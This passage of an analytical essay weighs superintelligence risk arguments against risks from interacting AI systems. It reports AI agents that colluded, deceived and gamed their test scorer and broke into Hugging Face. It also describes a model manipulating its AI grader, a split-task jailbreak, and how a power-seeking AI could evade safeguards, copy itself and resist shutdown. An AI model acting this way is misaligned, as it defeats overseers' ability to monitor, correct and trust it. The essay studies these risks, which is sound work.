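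*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models whether feedback outweighs diminishing returns. The feedback runs between fields of research and also through the economy, because higher output pays for more research. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, a point at which the equations give an infinite value for growth.

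The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He focuses on how long each loop takes. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, the first takes 12 months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total of 12 + 6 + 3 + … months never exceeds 24, so the model fits infinitely many generations into two years.

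If building and testing a new generation always takes at least a month, there is no singularity, because capability can double at most once a month. That would still be alarming, since 12 doublings in a year multiply capability by 4,096. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, if the nth generation takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), growth keeps speeding up, but the total time has no upper limit.

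The argument for worrying about loss of control doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith assumes neither an explosion nor one system that gets far ahead of the rest, and the systems he considers only have to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. He thinks many rival systems could also leave people powerless, just as chimpanzees have little control over their future even though no single human rules the world. An explosion would increase the risk mainly by giving people less time to notice and fix problems.

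### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and estimated how likely each was to be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying the estimates gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
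| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He published the result, about 5%, in April 2021. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

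He gave the third premise only 40% because testing might reveal most bad goals, and training hard against visible power-seeking might remove much of it. On the fifth premise, he noted that $1 trillion is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and that damage on this scale is far from the loss of all human power. Such a disaster could also lead to strict laws or international bans.

Small changes in the inputs have a large effect on the result. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives about 12%, and lowering each by ten gives about 1.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the inputs gave results ranging from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

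Multiplying probabilities can also bias the estimate downward. People hesitate to call any claim nearly certain, so an argument split into more steps tends to look less likely. Three steps at 80% each give 51%, but ten give only 11%. People may also not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the later ones. In a world where AI has already done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, safety measures have failed badly, and the next step might be more likely than it seems today.

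*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a related objection, which it compares with one from the AI researcher Nate Soares. Carlsmith asks how many things must go wrong for a catastrophe, but one could equally ask how many must go right for humanity to become safe. Suppose safety requires reliable training methods, restraint by every careless developer, and good security against theft, each with an 80% chance given the others. Multiplying these probabilities, as Carlsmith does with his, gives a 51% chance of safety and therefore a 49% risk.

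Carlsmith anticipated some of this. He restated the argument with three premises, and again in terms of what would have to go right, and still got about 5%. This is a weak check because he deliberately kept the answers consistent. A reader's comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* adds that defining the risk narrowly lowers the estimate. Carlsmith's 5% excludes, for example, anything that happens after 2070 and any catastrophe in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

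### The claim that everyone would die

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to El Louadi's summary in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), they claim that any superhuman AI will inevitably kill humanity.

The title makes the claim conditional on somebody building the machine, so it isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. If we take his first two premises as given, his other four numbers multiply to about 10%. Part of the gap between 10% and near certainty arises because Carlsmith's systems need not be superhuman at everything. Most of it comes from disagreement over whether people could detect bad goals before using a system and contain the damage afterwards.

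The five premises make a stronger case for a serious risk than for certain extinction. Under them, an AI system's goals may differ from the intended ones, and systems would tend to seek power. The conclusion that everyone would die also requires that training almost never produces acceptable goals and that no warning leads to an adequate response. OpenAI shut its agents down in the July incident, which shows that correction can work, but this does not settle the question because a superintelligence would be much harder to shut down.

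### AI's share of AI research

In September 2026, 22 researchers published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their case. In August, Anthropic reported that AI systems did 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

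These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share of work AI does also doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed, so it is unsurprising that Anthropic's September report does not show a sustained doubling.

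By the same arithmetic, AI's modest effect on research so far is weak evidence against a later explosion. Research would be ten times as fast once AI did 90% of the work instantly, and 100 times as fast at 99%. Most of the acceleration would come as AI took over the last and hardest tasks, if it could do them. The calculation assumes that tasks follow one another and that nobody uses the extra AI labour for new projects.

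Hinton and his co-authors argue that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that copying automated researchers could add the equivalent of millions more. They think preliminary evidence suggests this could overcome diminishing returns. They also warn that humans might have little or no oversight of the process, so a superintelligent system could permanently escape human control. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports their caveat that limited hardware, the difficulty of automating everything, and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

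Some forecasts now put automated AI research only a few years away. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, reports a paper's view that within two years AI could do most research projects that take several months. Clark and Pachocki both signed that paper in a personal capacity. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, writes that he reluctantly expects AI to carry out AI research from end to end. He put the chance of an AI building its successor without human involvement at about 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. Clark and Pachocki have seen research that outsiders have not, but they also have a commercial interest in the technology.

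AI researchers disagree about whether such a loop is possible and how dangerous it would be. CSET describes a more mundane reading of the same facts, in which AI tools resemble the spreadsheets that replaced paper. In May 2026, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* reported that humans were still involved in the process. If AI research continues to need people for a few essential tasks, its speed will depend on those people.

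### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject this scenario in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt it all take time, and adoption is especially slow where mistakes can cause serious harm. They expect that by the time AI is widely adopted, people will have learned how to control it, and that much of people's work will consist of doing so.

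"AI as Normal Technology" argues that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is an incoherent concept, and it rejects the idea of a sudden jump in capability. It also warns that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. It instead recommends making society resilient enough to absorb many kinds of failure.

Events in 2026 support part of this. Trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks, as Breeden said in June. But AI companies can use their own systems for research without waiting for banks or hospitals to adopt them. Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% in five months was not slow, even if the figure is imprecise. A dangerous system could emerge inside an AI company while the rest of the economy is still adopting much older ones.

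The disagreement about probability may also be smaller than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Carlsmith's estimate of 5%, or even 10%, also implies that such a catastrophe probably won't happen. A person could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast and still want protection against a 5% chance of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that some kinds of protection would make a normal future worse.

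### Whether AI would still need people

Richards and colleagues object that a rogue AI would depend on humans to mine the metals, run the power stations, make the chips and lay the cables it needs. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and keep humanity alive. Killing everyone would make sense only once the whole supply chain was automated, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Each step towards full automation, or towards autonomous weapons of mass destruction, would give people a chance to intervene.

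They also dispute the idea that intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that killed many species more intelligent than plants. Carlsmith agrees that such comparisons are far from conclusive.

The point about supply chains has held up well, since nothing in 2026 suggests that AI could maintain its own hardware without people. This dependence makes it less plausible that a system acting in its own interest would quickly cause human extinction, but it doesn't rule out a permanent loss of control. A system that needed workers could pay, deceive or threaten them, as human rulers have done. It could also behave well until it no longer needed them.

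Checkpoints help only if people recognise them and are willing to stop. OpenAI saw signs of unauthorised messages between its agents weeks before the July attack and resumed its tests anyway. A new data centre or weapons factory would be easier to notice than a message board, but its owners would expect to profit from it.

Richards and colleagues compare the case for making AI extinction a global priority with Pascal's wager, in which any probability above zero of an infinite punishment justifies acting to avoid it. This is a sound objection to anyone who relies only on the size of the disaster. It has less force against Carlsmith, who estimates the risk at 5%, because people routinely take precautions against ordinary risks of that size. The dispute is then over whether his estimate is reasonable or should be far lower.

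### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi tested the argument against the record of 2023 to 2025. He found no case of sustained self-improvement, independent strategic awareness, or lethal misalignment that nobody could fix. By his account, experiments in self-improvement levelled off after one or two cycles, and humans devised every major advance in AI design in that period. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

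Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears. No model can score above 100% on MMLU, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. El Louadi also shows AI progress as a smooth line, but he calculated the line by applying a smooth formula to the growth in computing power, so it could not have shown a sudden acceleration caused by AI improving itself.

His strongest point is that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. How much more depends on how likely the explosion theory made one by now. Suppose someone gives the theory a 10% chance of being true. If the theory implies a 90% chance of no explosion so far, Bayes' rule lowers that 10% only to 9.1%. If it implies a 20% chance, the 10% falls to 2.2%. The smaller reduction seems closer to the truth, because for most of those sixty years no machine could do AI research at all.

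El Louadi's claim that the key steps are unobserved is also out of date for some of the early steps, though it still holds for the most dangerous ones. AI still has not repeatedly improved itself without people, but its share of the work of improving AI has grown quickly. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists situational awareness as a precondition of Carlsmith's argument. The July agents came close to this when they read about their own test and planned how to deceive its scorer. They showed no long-term plan to gain power over people, and their misalignment killed nobody.

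### An opponent that adapts

Carlsmith compares a superintelligence with a nuclear leak. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or change its behaviour when people build a barrier. A system that sought power would look for a way round the barrier. A safeguard that catches 99 of every 100 accidental faults works well against accidents, but an opponent that knew about the remaining gap could use it every time.

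Most of the safeguards that ended the earlier failures would also be less effective against an opponent. A circuit breaker that halts trading after a 7% fall protects against runaway selling, but an opponent could stop at 6%, or trigger a halt on purpose when it wanted the market closed. AWS engineers ended their outage by switching off faulty automation, which did not resist and had no copies running elsewhere. Carlsmith suggests that a system might copy itself to so many computers that people could remove it only through an extreme measure such as shutting down the internet.

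Such a system could also exploit fragile markets and networks. It could steal money or computing power by hacking, take control of automated factories or power grids, and weaken banks and governments so that they responded badly. People have already done some of this with much less ability. Sarao's false orders, for example, misled other traders' programs in the E-mini market. The Spanish cascade shows how little time operators might have to respond if an attacker found the right place to start one. In a crisis, other misaligned systems might also decide that cooperating with people was no longer worthwhile.

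Stronger grids and markets would take away some of these tools but would not remove the danger, because a system could also gain power peacefully. It could sell useful services, earn money and become too important to switch off, without causing a failure that anyone would investigate.

Taking over would still be difficult. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide, scientific experiments take time, and people would have other AI systems to help them detect and resist an attack. Carlsmith therefore does not think a system that sought power would necessarily get it. Hinton and his co-authors want governments to create a way to shut down high-stakes AI experiments, and to write emergency plans for a loss of control, while people still direct the research.

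## What the cases share and where they differ

A five-second halt was enough to stop the trading programs of 2010, but a superintelligence might find a way around such a halt. Several published classifications of failures among AI systems make it easier to compare cases this different.

### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion by the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate. The two driving models that blocked an ambulance are an example of miscoordination, and rival petrol stations' programs that keep prices high are one of collusion. Conflict includes overusing a shared resource as well as fighting. In one experiment, language models shared simulated fisheries and pastures, and even the best model's agents used up the resource in nearly half the runs.

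Seven risk factors can lead to these failures, largely regardless of the agents' goals:

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A trading agent learned to distort a financial benchmark, which misled other traders |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their links alter the whole network | Errors built up as a language model repeatedly rewrote news articles |
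| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour | When simulated agents inherited successful strategies, cooperation declined among GPT-4 agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another cause runaway effects | Two pricing bots on Amazon drove a biology textbook to $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises, or can't take them back | The Soviet Union automated nuclear retaliation in case its leaders were incapacitated |
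| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that its members lack | Termites build a mound that no single termite could build |
| Multi-agent security | Having many agents creates new ways to attack | An attacker splits a harmful task between two models that each seem safe |

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no clear case of emergent agency among advanced AI agents, so they used termites as their example. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may be such a case, because the group could learn from being scored in a way that a lone agent could not. The attack also counts as collusion, since the definition includes agents with compatible goals that cooperate in ways people don't want.

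The classification lists the Flash Crash under network effects and destabilising dynamics but under none of the three failure modes, which depend on the agents' goals. Those goals explain little about an accident like this one. The CrowdStrike outage and the Spanish blackout would be equally hard to assign to a failure mode. The classification also leaves out any risk that a single AI system could pose in essentially the same way, so it excludes the main argument about superintelligence.

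### Agents that leave, and agents under one owner

Darius and colleagues list 17 risks from interacting AI systems, in seven categories. Two depend on timing. Start-up risks come from early mistakes that spread, as when one welfare agency's software labels a claimant "high risk" and other agencies' systems treat the label as fact. Limit risks appear later, when agents settle into a harmful pattern such as herding. Four of the other five categories cover communication, coalitions, shared resources and growing complexity.

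The last category, exit, is the most useful addition to the earlier scheme. Its only entry is the risk that agents come to distrust the others and leave, which could bring down the system. Departures made several of the recorded failures worse. Trading firms paused their programs during the Flash Crash, and Spanish generators disconnected as the voltage rose. Protective rules rather than distrust caused these departures, so the category should probably include other reasons for leaving.

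Darius and colleagues use "strong coupling" for agents so similar and trusting that they copy one another's mistakes, which can happen slowly. The term is easy to confuse with Perrow's "tight coupling", which means that there is little slack between parts.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider agents that a single organisation controls. Writing for the Gradient Institute in Australia, they describe six ways such agents can fail, with invented examples:

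- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and others order materials and book lorries for the larger number.
- **Communication failures:** one agent calls a damaged substation "stable", and another tells the public to use power normally, which overloads it.
- **Monoculture collapse:** five fraud detectors built on the same model all miss the same fraud.
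- **Conformity bias:** a panel of agents adopts the first confident suggestion.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** one agent orders extra stock to meet demand without anticipating that another will raise the price and destroy that demand.
- **Mixed motives:** a purchasing agent splits its orders into amounts of $9,999 to avoid an approval limit set at the request of a cash-saving agent.

Monoculture and conformity can look alike from outside but need different remedies. Agents in a monoculture make the same mistake without contact, so separating them doesn't help. Conformity spreads through contact, and it may have contributed to the July attack, since at least one agent cited its peers' participation.

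Reid and colleagues also warn that a cautious choice can concentrate risk. A government that approves one model for all its departments has less to test, but any flaw in that model affects every department.

### No probabilities and no scale

An engineer can use these classifications to decide what to look for, but not how worried to be. Darius and colleagues define risk by the probability and extent of harm, but give neither for any of their 17 risks. Reid and colleagues leave out severity because it depends on what an organisation uses its agents for, though they suggest asking how far and how fast harm could spread, and whether people could reverse it. Hammond and colleagues say that estimating likelihood and severity will require new methods.

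As a result, the same category can include events of very different severity. The feedback loop that drove up the textbook's price was harmless, while the Flash Crash briefly wiped about $1 trillion off the value of US shares. A long list of risks is therefore not evidence that the total danger is large.

### The seven cases side by side

The table compares the cases on six questions. In the two scenario rows, a "yes" in the last column is an assumption rather than a finding.

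| Case and type of evidence | What interacted? | How fast? | What linked the parts? | What harm followed? | What stopped it? | Could it become irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash (event) | Many firms' trading programs | Minutes, with the worst falls in seconds | Prices and arbitrage | Brief price collapse and some lasting losses | A trading halt, then returning buyers | No sign of this; most prices recovered within the hour |
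| Financial agents with shared models (model) | Simulated AI wealth managers | Days | Prices, shared models and similar selling rules | Deeper simulated crashes | Slower trades, varied rules and caps reduced it | Not tested; a real bank run could destroy a bank |
| Pricing programs (experiments and field data) | Competing sellers' programs | Gradual, sometimes lasting years | Rivals' prices or a shared supplier | Customers overpaid | Courts and settlements in some cases | Mostly no; refunds are possible |
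| Cloud and grid failures (events) | Updates, servers, generators and safety devices | Seconds to hours | Databases, voltage or a shared update | Outages and blackouts | Mostly engineers | No sign of this; service returned |
| Attack on Hugging Face (event) | About 1,200 OpenAI agents | Days | A message board and mostly one model | A break-in and copied data | Hugging Face's lockout and OpenAI's shutdown | No, apart from the loss of privacy |
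| Accumulating failures (scenario) | AI systems and social institutions | Years, or minutes in a flash war | Mutual dependence | Collapse or loss of human influence | Nothing, if institutions fail | Yes, if something prevents recovery |
| Escaped superintelligence (scenario) | One system, perhaps with copies, and people | Disputed | Its access to networks, money and people | Loss of human control, perhaps extinction | Nothing, if it defeats correction | Yes |

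### When every part passes its test

In several of these cases, testing each part separately would have revealed no fault. The trading programs of 2010 did what their owners had built them to do, and so did the simulated wealth managers. The Virginia data centres disconnected from the grid because two protective systems followed their settings.

Hammond and colleagues make the same point about alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on the wishes of the person it serves. They argue that even capable, aligned agents with similar goals can cause a disaster together. They wrote in 2025 that developers were still testing their systems in isolation.

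Their experiment with news articles shows how such a test can mislead. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 articles repeatedly in different styles, and after each rewrite checked how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If each rewrite lost an equal share, the loss would be about 6% per rewrite, and accuracy after the first would still be about 90%. A publisher that tested a single rewrite might accept that loss. Some of the decline may come from the changes of style, such as making an article humorous.

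Combining models can also defeat their safeguards. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, single models produced deliberately vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. When researchers split the work between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them, the pair produced such code 43% of the time.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Twenty different models need 20 individual tests, but they form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Even testing every pair could miss a fault like the one at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which appeared only when two copies of the same program ran with an unusual delay between them.

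The pattern has exceptions. CrowdStrike's update was faulty in itself, and some Spanish generators disconnected when the rules required them to stay on. OpenAI's agents had also learned to cheat before they found one another, so a good test of a single agent might have revealed the problem. A superintelligence might behave well only during the test, and adding more systems to the test would not solve that.

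### Speed and the chance to intervene

The critics describe machines that act faster than people can follow. That fits the last seconds of the E-mini's fall and the Spanish cascade, which took about half a minute, but it fits the other recorded cases much less well. AWS engineers had hours, OpenAI had 11 days, and overcharged tenants had years. They had enough time, but they either didn't notice the problem or didn't understand it.

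People can also be warned and still make the wrong decision. Hammond and colleagues recount that in 2003 an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane in Iraq, killing both people on board. The system's operators had one minute to override it but trusted it. More time would have helped only if it had led them to doubt the system.

### Whether anything works against correction

A superintelligence with the wrong goals would plan against the people trying to correct it. Nothing in the Spanish grid tried to prolong the blackout, and the trading programs had no reason to evade a halt. The July agents came closer to resisting, since they tried to deceive their scorer and rebuilt their message board, but there is no sign that they resisted shutdown.

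AI systems can be hard to correct even if they don't resist, because people may resist on their behalf. A landlord who profits from high rents has reason to defend the software that recommends them. Competition drives gradual disempowerment, so even a manager who sees the danger may go along with it.

The effect of stopping the activity also varies. When the exchange stopped E-mini trading, the price stopped falling, and when OpenAI ended its agents' runs, they could no longer attack anyone. When a power grid stops, the outage is itself the harm, and people aren't safe until engineers restart the system. The same would be true of hospitals that depended completely on AI. Switching off one machine would achieve little against a superintelligence with copies elsewhere.

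### Capability or connection

One way to find the source of a danger is to imagine removing the links between systems, and then making the systems less capable. Without arbitrage between E-minis and shares, much less of the fall in 2010 would have reached the stock market. Making the trading programs less capable would probably have changed little, since they were already simple. The danger came mostly from the links between systems, as it did in the Spanish blackout, which did not require AI.

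The opposite is true of a superintelligence. Limiting its abilities would remove most of the danger, while removing every other AI system would leave the danger in place. The July attack depended on both the agents' abilities and their communication with each other. They could not have broken into Hugging Face without hacking skills, and would have found it much harder to combine their discoveries without a message board.

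CrowdStrike's failure fits neither description, because it came from a shared update.

### How far the record supports claims of catastrophe

None of the recorded cases came near an existential catastrophe. How reassuring this is depends on the number of comparable cases. Suppose that each failure has the same chance p of ending in catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that n failures all end without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest risk that the record leaves plausible, which for large n is about

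p = 3/n

The 18,520 very fast price jumps that Johnson and colleagues counted give an upper limit on risk of about 0.016% per jump. This is good evidence that a brief jump in one share price is not dangerous to humanity, even though the jumps were not fully independent. The July incident is the only case here of an attack by hundreds of cooperating AI agents. With one case, the exact formula rules out only risks above 95%, which is almost no information.

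The calculation also assumes that future failures will resemble past ones, but the next failure could be worse if agents are more capable, or milder if safeguards improve. Human extinction also cannot appear in the record of past failures, because nobody would be left to record it.

However, the lack of reassurance in the recorded cases is not itself evidence of danger. The cases show that failures can spread between systems and that AI agents can organise themselves for an attack, which supports predicting more failures that cost billions or disrupt whole countries. Reid and colleagues expect banks, energy providers and health services to deploy large groups of agents, which could expose millions of people to a single failure. But an irreversible catastrophe requires something that keeps people from recovering, and nothing in these cases did. Both scenarios assume such an obstacle, either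 institutions too weak to repair the damage or AI that fights back.

### Where the division breaks down

The number of AI systems involved is a poor predictor of whether people could recover. Nearly all the agents in the July attack were copies of one model, so they could count as one system or many. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can spread the huge cost of training a model over millions of copies. A superintelligence might therefore also run as many copies, which could miscoordinate or share a flaw.

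Many limited systems could also produce the dangers that people associate with one powerful system. Hammond and colleagues raise the more speculative possibility that Good's intelligence explosion could happen in a network of AI agents, with the group repeatedly improving itself by automating AI research even if no member could do this alone.

Both problems also affect plans for controlling advanced AI. Many of these plans use one AI system to supervise another, so they fail if the two collude or if one manipulates the other. To test the second possibility, Hammond and colleagues trained a small language model on documents that described how to manipulate such models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible, but did not ask it to manipulate the scorer. When told that another AI would score the reviews, the model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4%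 of cases, and got scores of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried this when told that the scorer was human.

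## Whether attention to superintelligence crowds out other risks

Critics who say that attention to superintelligence crowds out attention to the risks from interacting AI systems have to show both that people neglect these risks and that the focus on superintelligence is the reason. A topic can get a smaller share of attention even as the total attention it gets grows. For example, if superintelligence's share of funding for AI risk research doubles from 10% to 20%, the share for all other risks falls from 90% to 80%, but the amount they receive falls only if total funding grows by less than 12.5%.

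### What AI laws and policies cover

The best evidence of neglect comes from government documents. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check which risks appear in more than 950 laws, standards and other documents on AI from AGORA, a database maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET, the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an April 2026 update that extended the count to more than 1,000 documents.

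Multi-agent risks were among the least covered topics both times, along with the welfare of AI systems and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. In the newer results, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the bottom five of 24 topics also include the centralisation of power and environmental harm.

However, superintelligence doesn't seem to have crowded them out. The documents most often covered security flaws in AI systems, unreliable performance, privacy and lack of transparency. Misalignment, the category closest to the argument about superintelligence, was in neither the top five nor the bottom five.

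The count has several weaknesses. The researchers have tested the language model on only six documents and are still working on a fuller test. They found that the model sometimes recorded coverage where a document merely used the language of governance, and they disregard its result for "governance failure" because it applied that category incorrectly. Overcounting wouldn't by itself explain why the model found so little coverage of multi-agent risks. But most of the documents counted are American, and many are federal proposals that may never become law. The latest results also use a copy of the database from 23 March 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

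### Rules that apply to machines of every kind

AGORA is meant to include only documents that directly address AI, so it presumably leaves out many of the rules that limit harmful interaction between machines today. For example, the price bands on US stock exchanges apply to every order, whether it comes from a person, a simple program or an AI agent. The N−1 rule protects a power grid from cascades regardless of what controls it.

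Financial regulators were working on risks from interacting systems long before AI agents became a concern. Their staff spent months reconstructing the Flash Crash, and central bankers such as Breeden and Barr now warn about AI agents that act alike. Regulators may still be doing too little, but finance is poor evidence that attention to superintelligence crowds out work on these risks.

General AI policy has also begun to address risks from interacting AI systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, focuses on groups of agents built on language models and discusses why governing a group differs from governing a single agent. These risks are probably most neglected where no existing regulator is responsible for the agents' interactions, such as when hundreds of agents share a message board inside one company.

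### Experts, companies and money

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 AI risk specialists about the same 24 types of risk in three rounds in late 2025. Neither misalignment nor multi-agent risks made the top five for severity or for concern. If the specialists were preoccupied with superintelligence, we would expect misalignment to rank near the top of their concerns. Each specialist could name three top concerns, so if their choices had been spread evenly, 12.5% of them would have named each risk. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% named.

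Some concern about superintelligence may be counted under another category, "dangerous capabilities", which ranked in both top fives. That category includes harm from misaligned systems as well as from people who misuse AI.

The specialists also gave every risk on the list, including multi-agent risks, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far less than human extinction. People who volunteer for a survey like this may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, it is hard to justify how little attention AI policy gives to multi-agent risks.

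AI companies' policies seem to focus more on superintelligence than laws do. The online essay *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scores Anthropic's safety policy at 2.3 for alignment and control but 0.3 for economic and systemic risks. Google DeepMind's policy gets 2.3 and 0.0, while the European Union's AI Act gets only 1.3 for alignment and control. The essay's category of systemic risks may not match the risks from interacting AI systems, so these scores are only weak evidence that the companies pay less attention to those risks.

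Funding is harder to compare. Müller and Spielkamp, citing a 2023 forum post, report in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, directed $336 million to AI safety research. There seems to be no comparable total for research on interacting AI systems, nor any count of papers or staff that separates it from research on superintelligence.

Counting the projects on each risk would be difficult because many address both. For example, when Hammond and colleagues tested whether one model would manipulate another that was scoring it, they were studying interaction, but also a weakness in plans to have AI supervise a superintelligence. At least one institution, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published their report, does specialize in interaction between AI systems.

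### The case that superintelligence is a distraction

Before ChatGPT was released, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing problems. One of them pointed out that such stories are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The UK House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

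O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains how superintelligence might distract policymakers from other risks. Like Richards and colleagues, he starts from the fact that policymakers have limited time and money. He points to the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023, which applied only to models more powerful than any then available. The companies therefore promised little about products they were already bringing to market.

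O'Shaughnessy also worries that fear of superintelligence limits who takes part in decisions about AI. It makes AI look like a matter of national security, so decisions move to bodies such as the US National Security Council, where civil rights groups have no seat. Policymakers could also use that fear to justify expensive policies, such as requiring a licence to train an advanced model, which would favour large companies over small ones.

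Müller and Spielkamp, who write for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, see a more fundamental conflict than a shortage of time. Some philosophers compare risks by multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of lives at stake, including those of future generations. By this method, a 1% chance of losing a trillion future lives counts as 10 billion deaths, more than the number of people alive today. Almost any present harm counts for less, even if the 1% is little more than a guess.

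They also suspect that people who use this method favour dangers with short, simple causal chains. A longer chain might run from human rights violations to weaker democracies, then to countries that can't cooperate against an existential threat. This resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to catastrophe. An AI expert quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly called it a misconception that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI rather than from structural harms that accumulate slowly.

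An opinion article on the technology news site ITWeb applies the complaint to recent incidents in which AI agents behaved unexpectedly. It argues that saying an agent has "gone rogue" hides ordinary failures such as excessive permissions, exposed credentials and poor supervision. Those failures only partly explain the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents had also learned to cheat.

These critics mostly want more attention for privacy, discrimination, jobs, disinformation and corporate power. Like Richards and colleagues, they don't list accidents among interacting AI systems. Even if superintelligence distracts from the problems they name, more attention to those problems would not necessarily help research on interacting systems.

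### Three experiments on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about other harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain.

Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential threats, its present harms, or its benefits, or they read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in style. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing certain outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

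The table shows the effect of reading about existential threats. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12* |
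| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42* | +0.11* |

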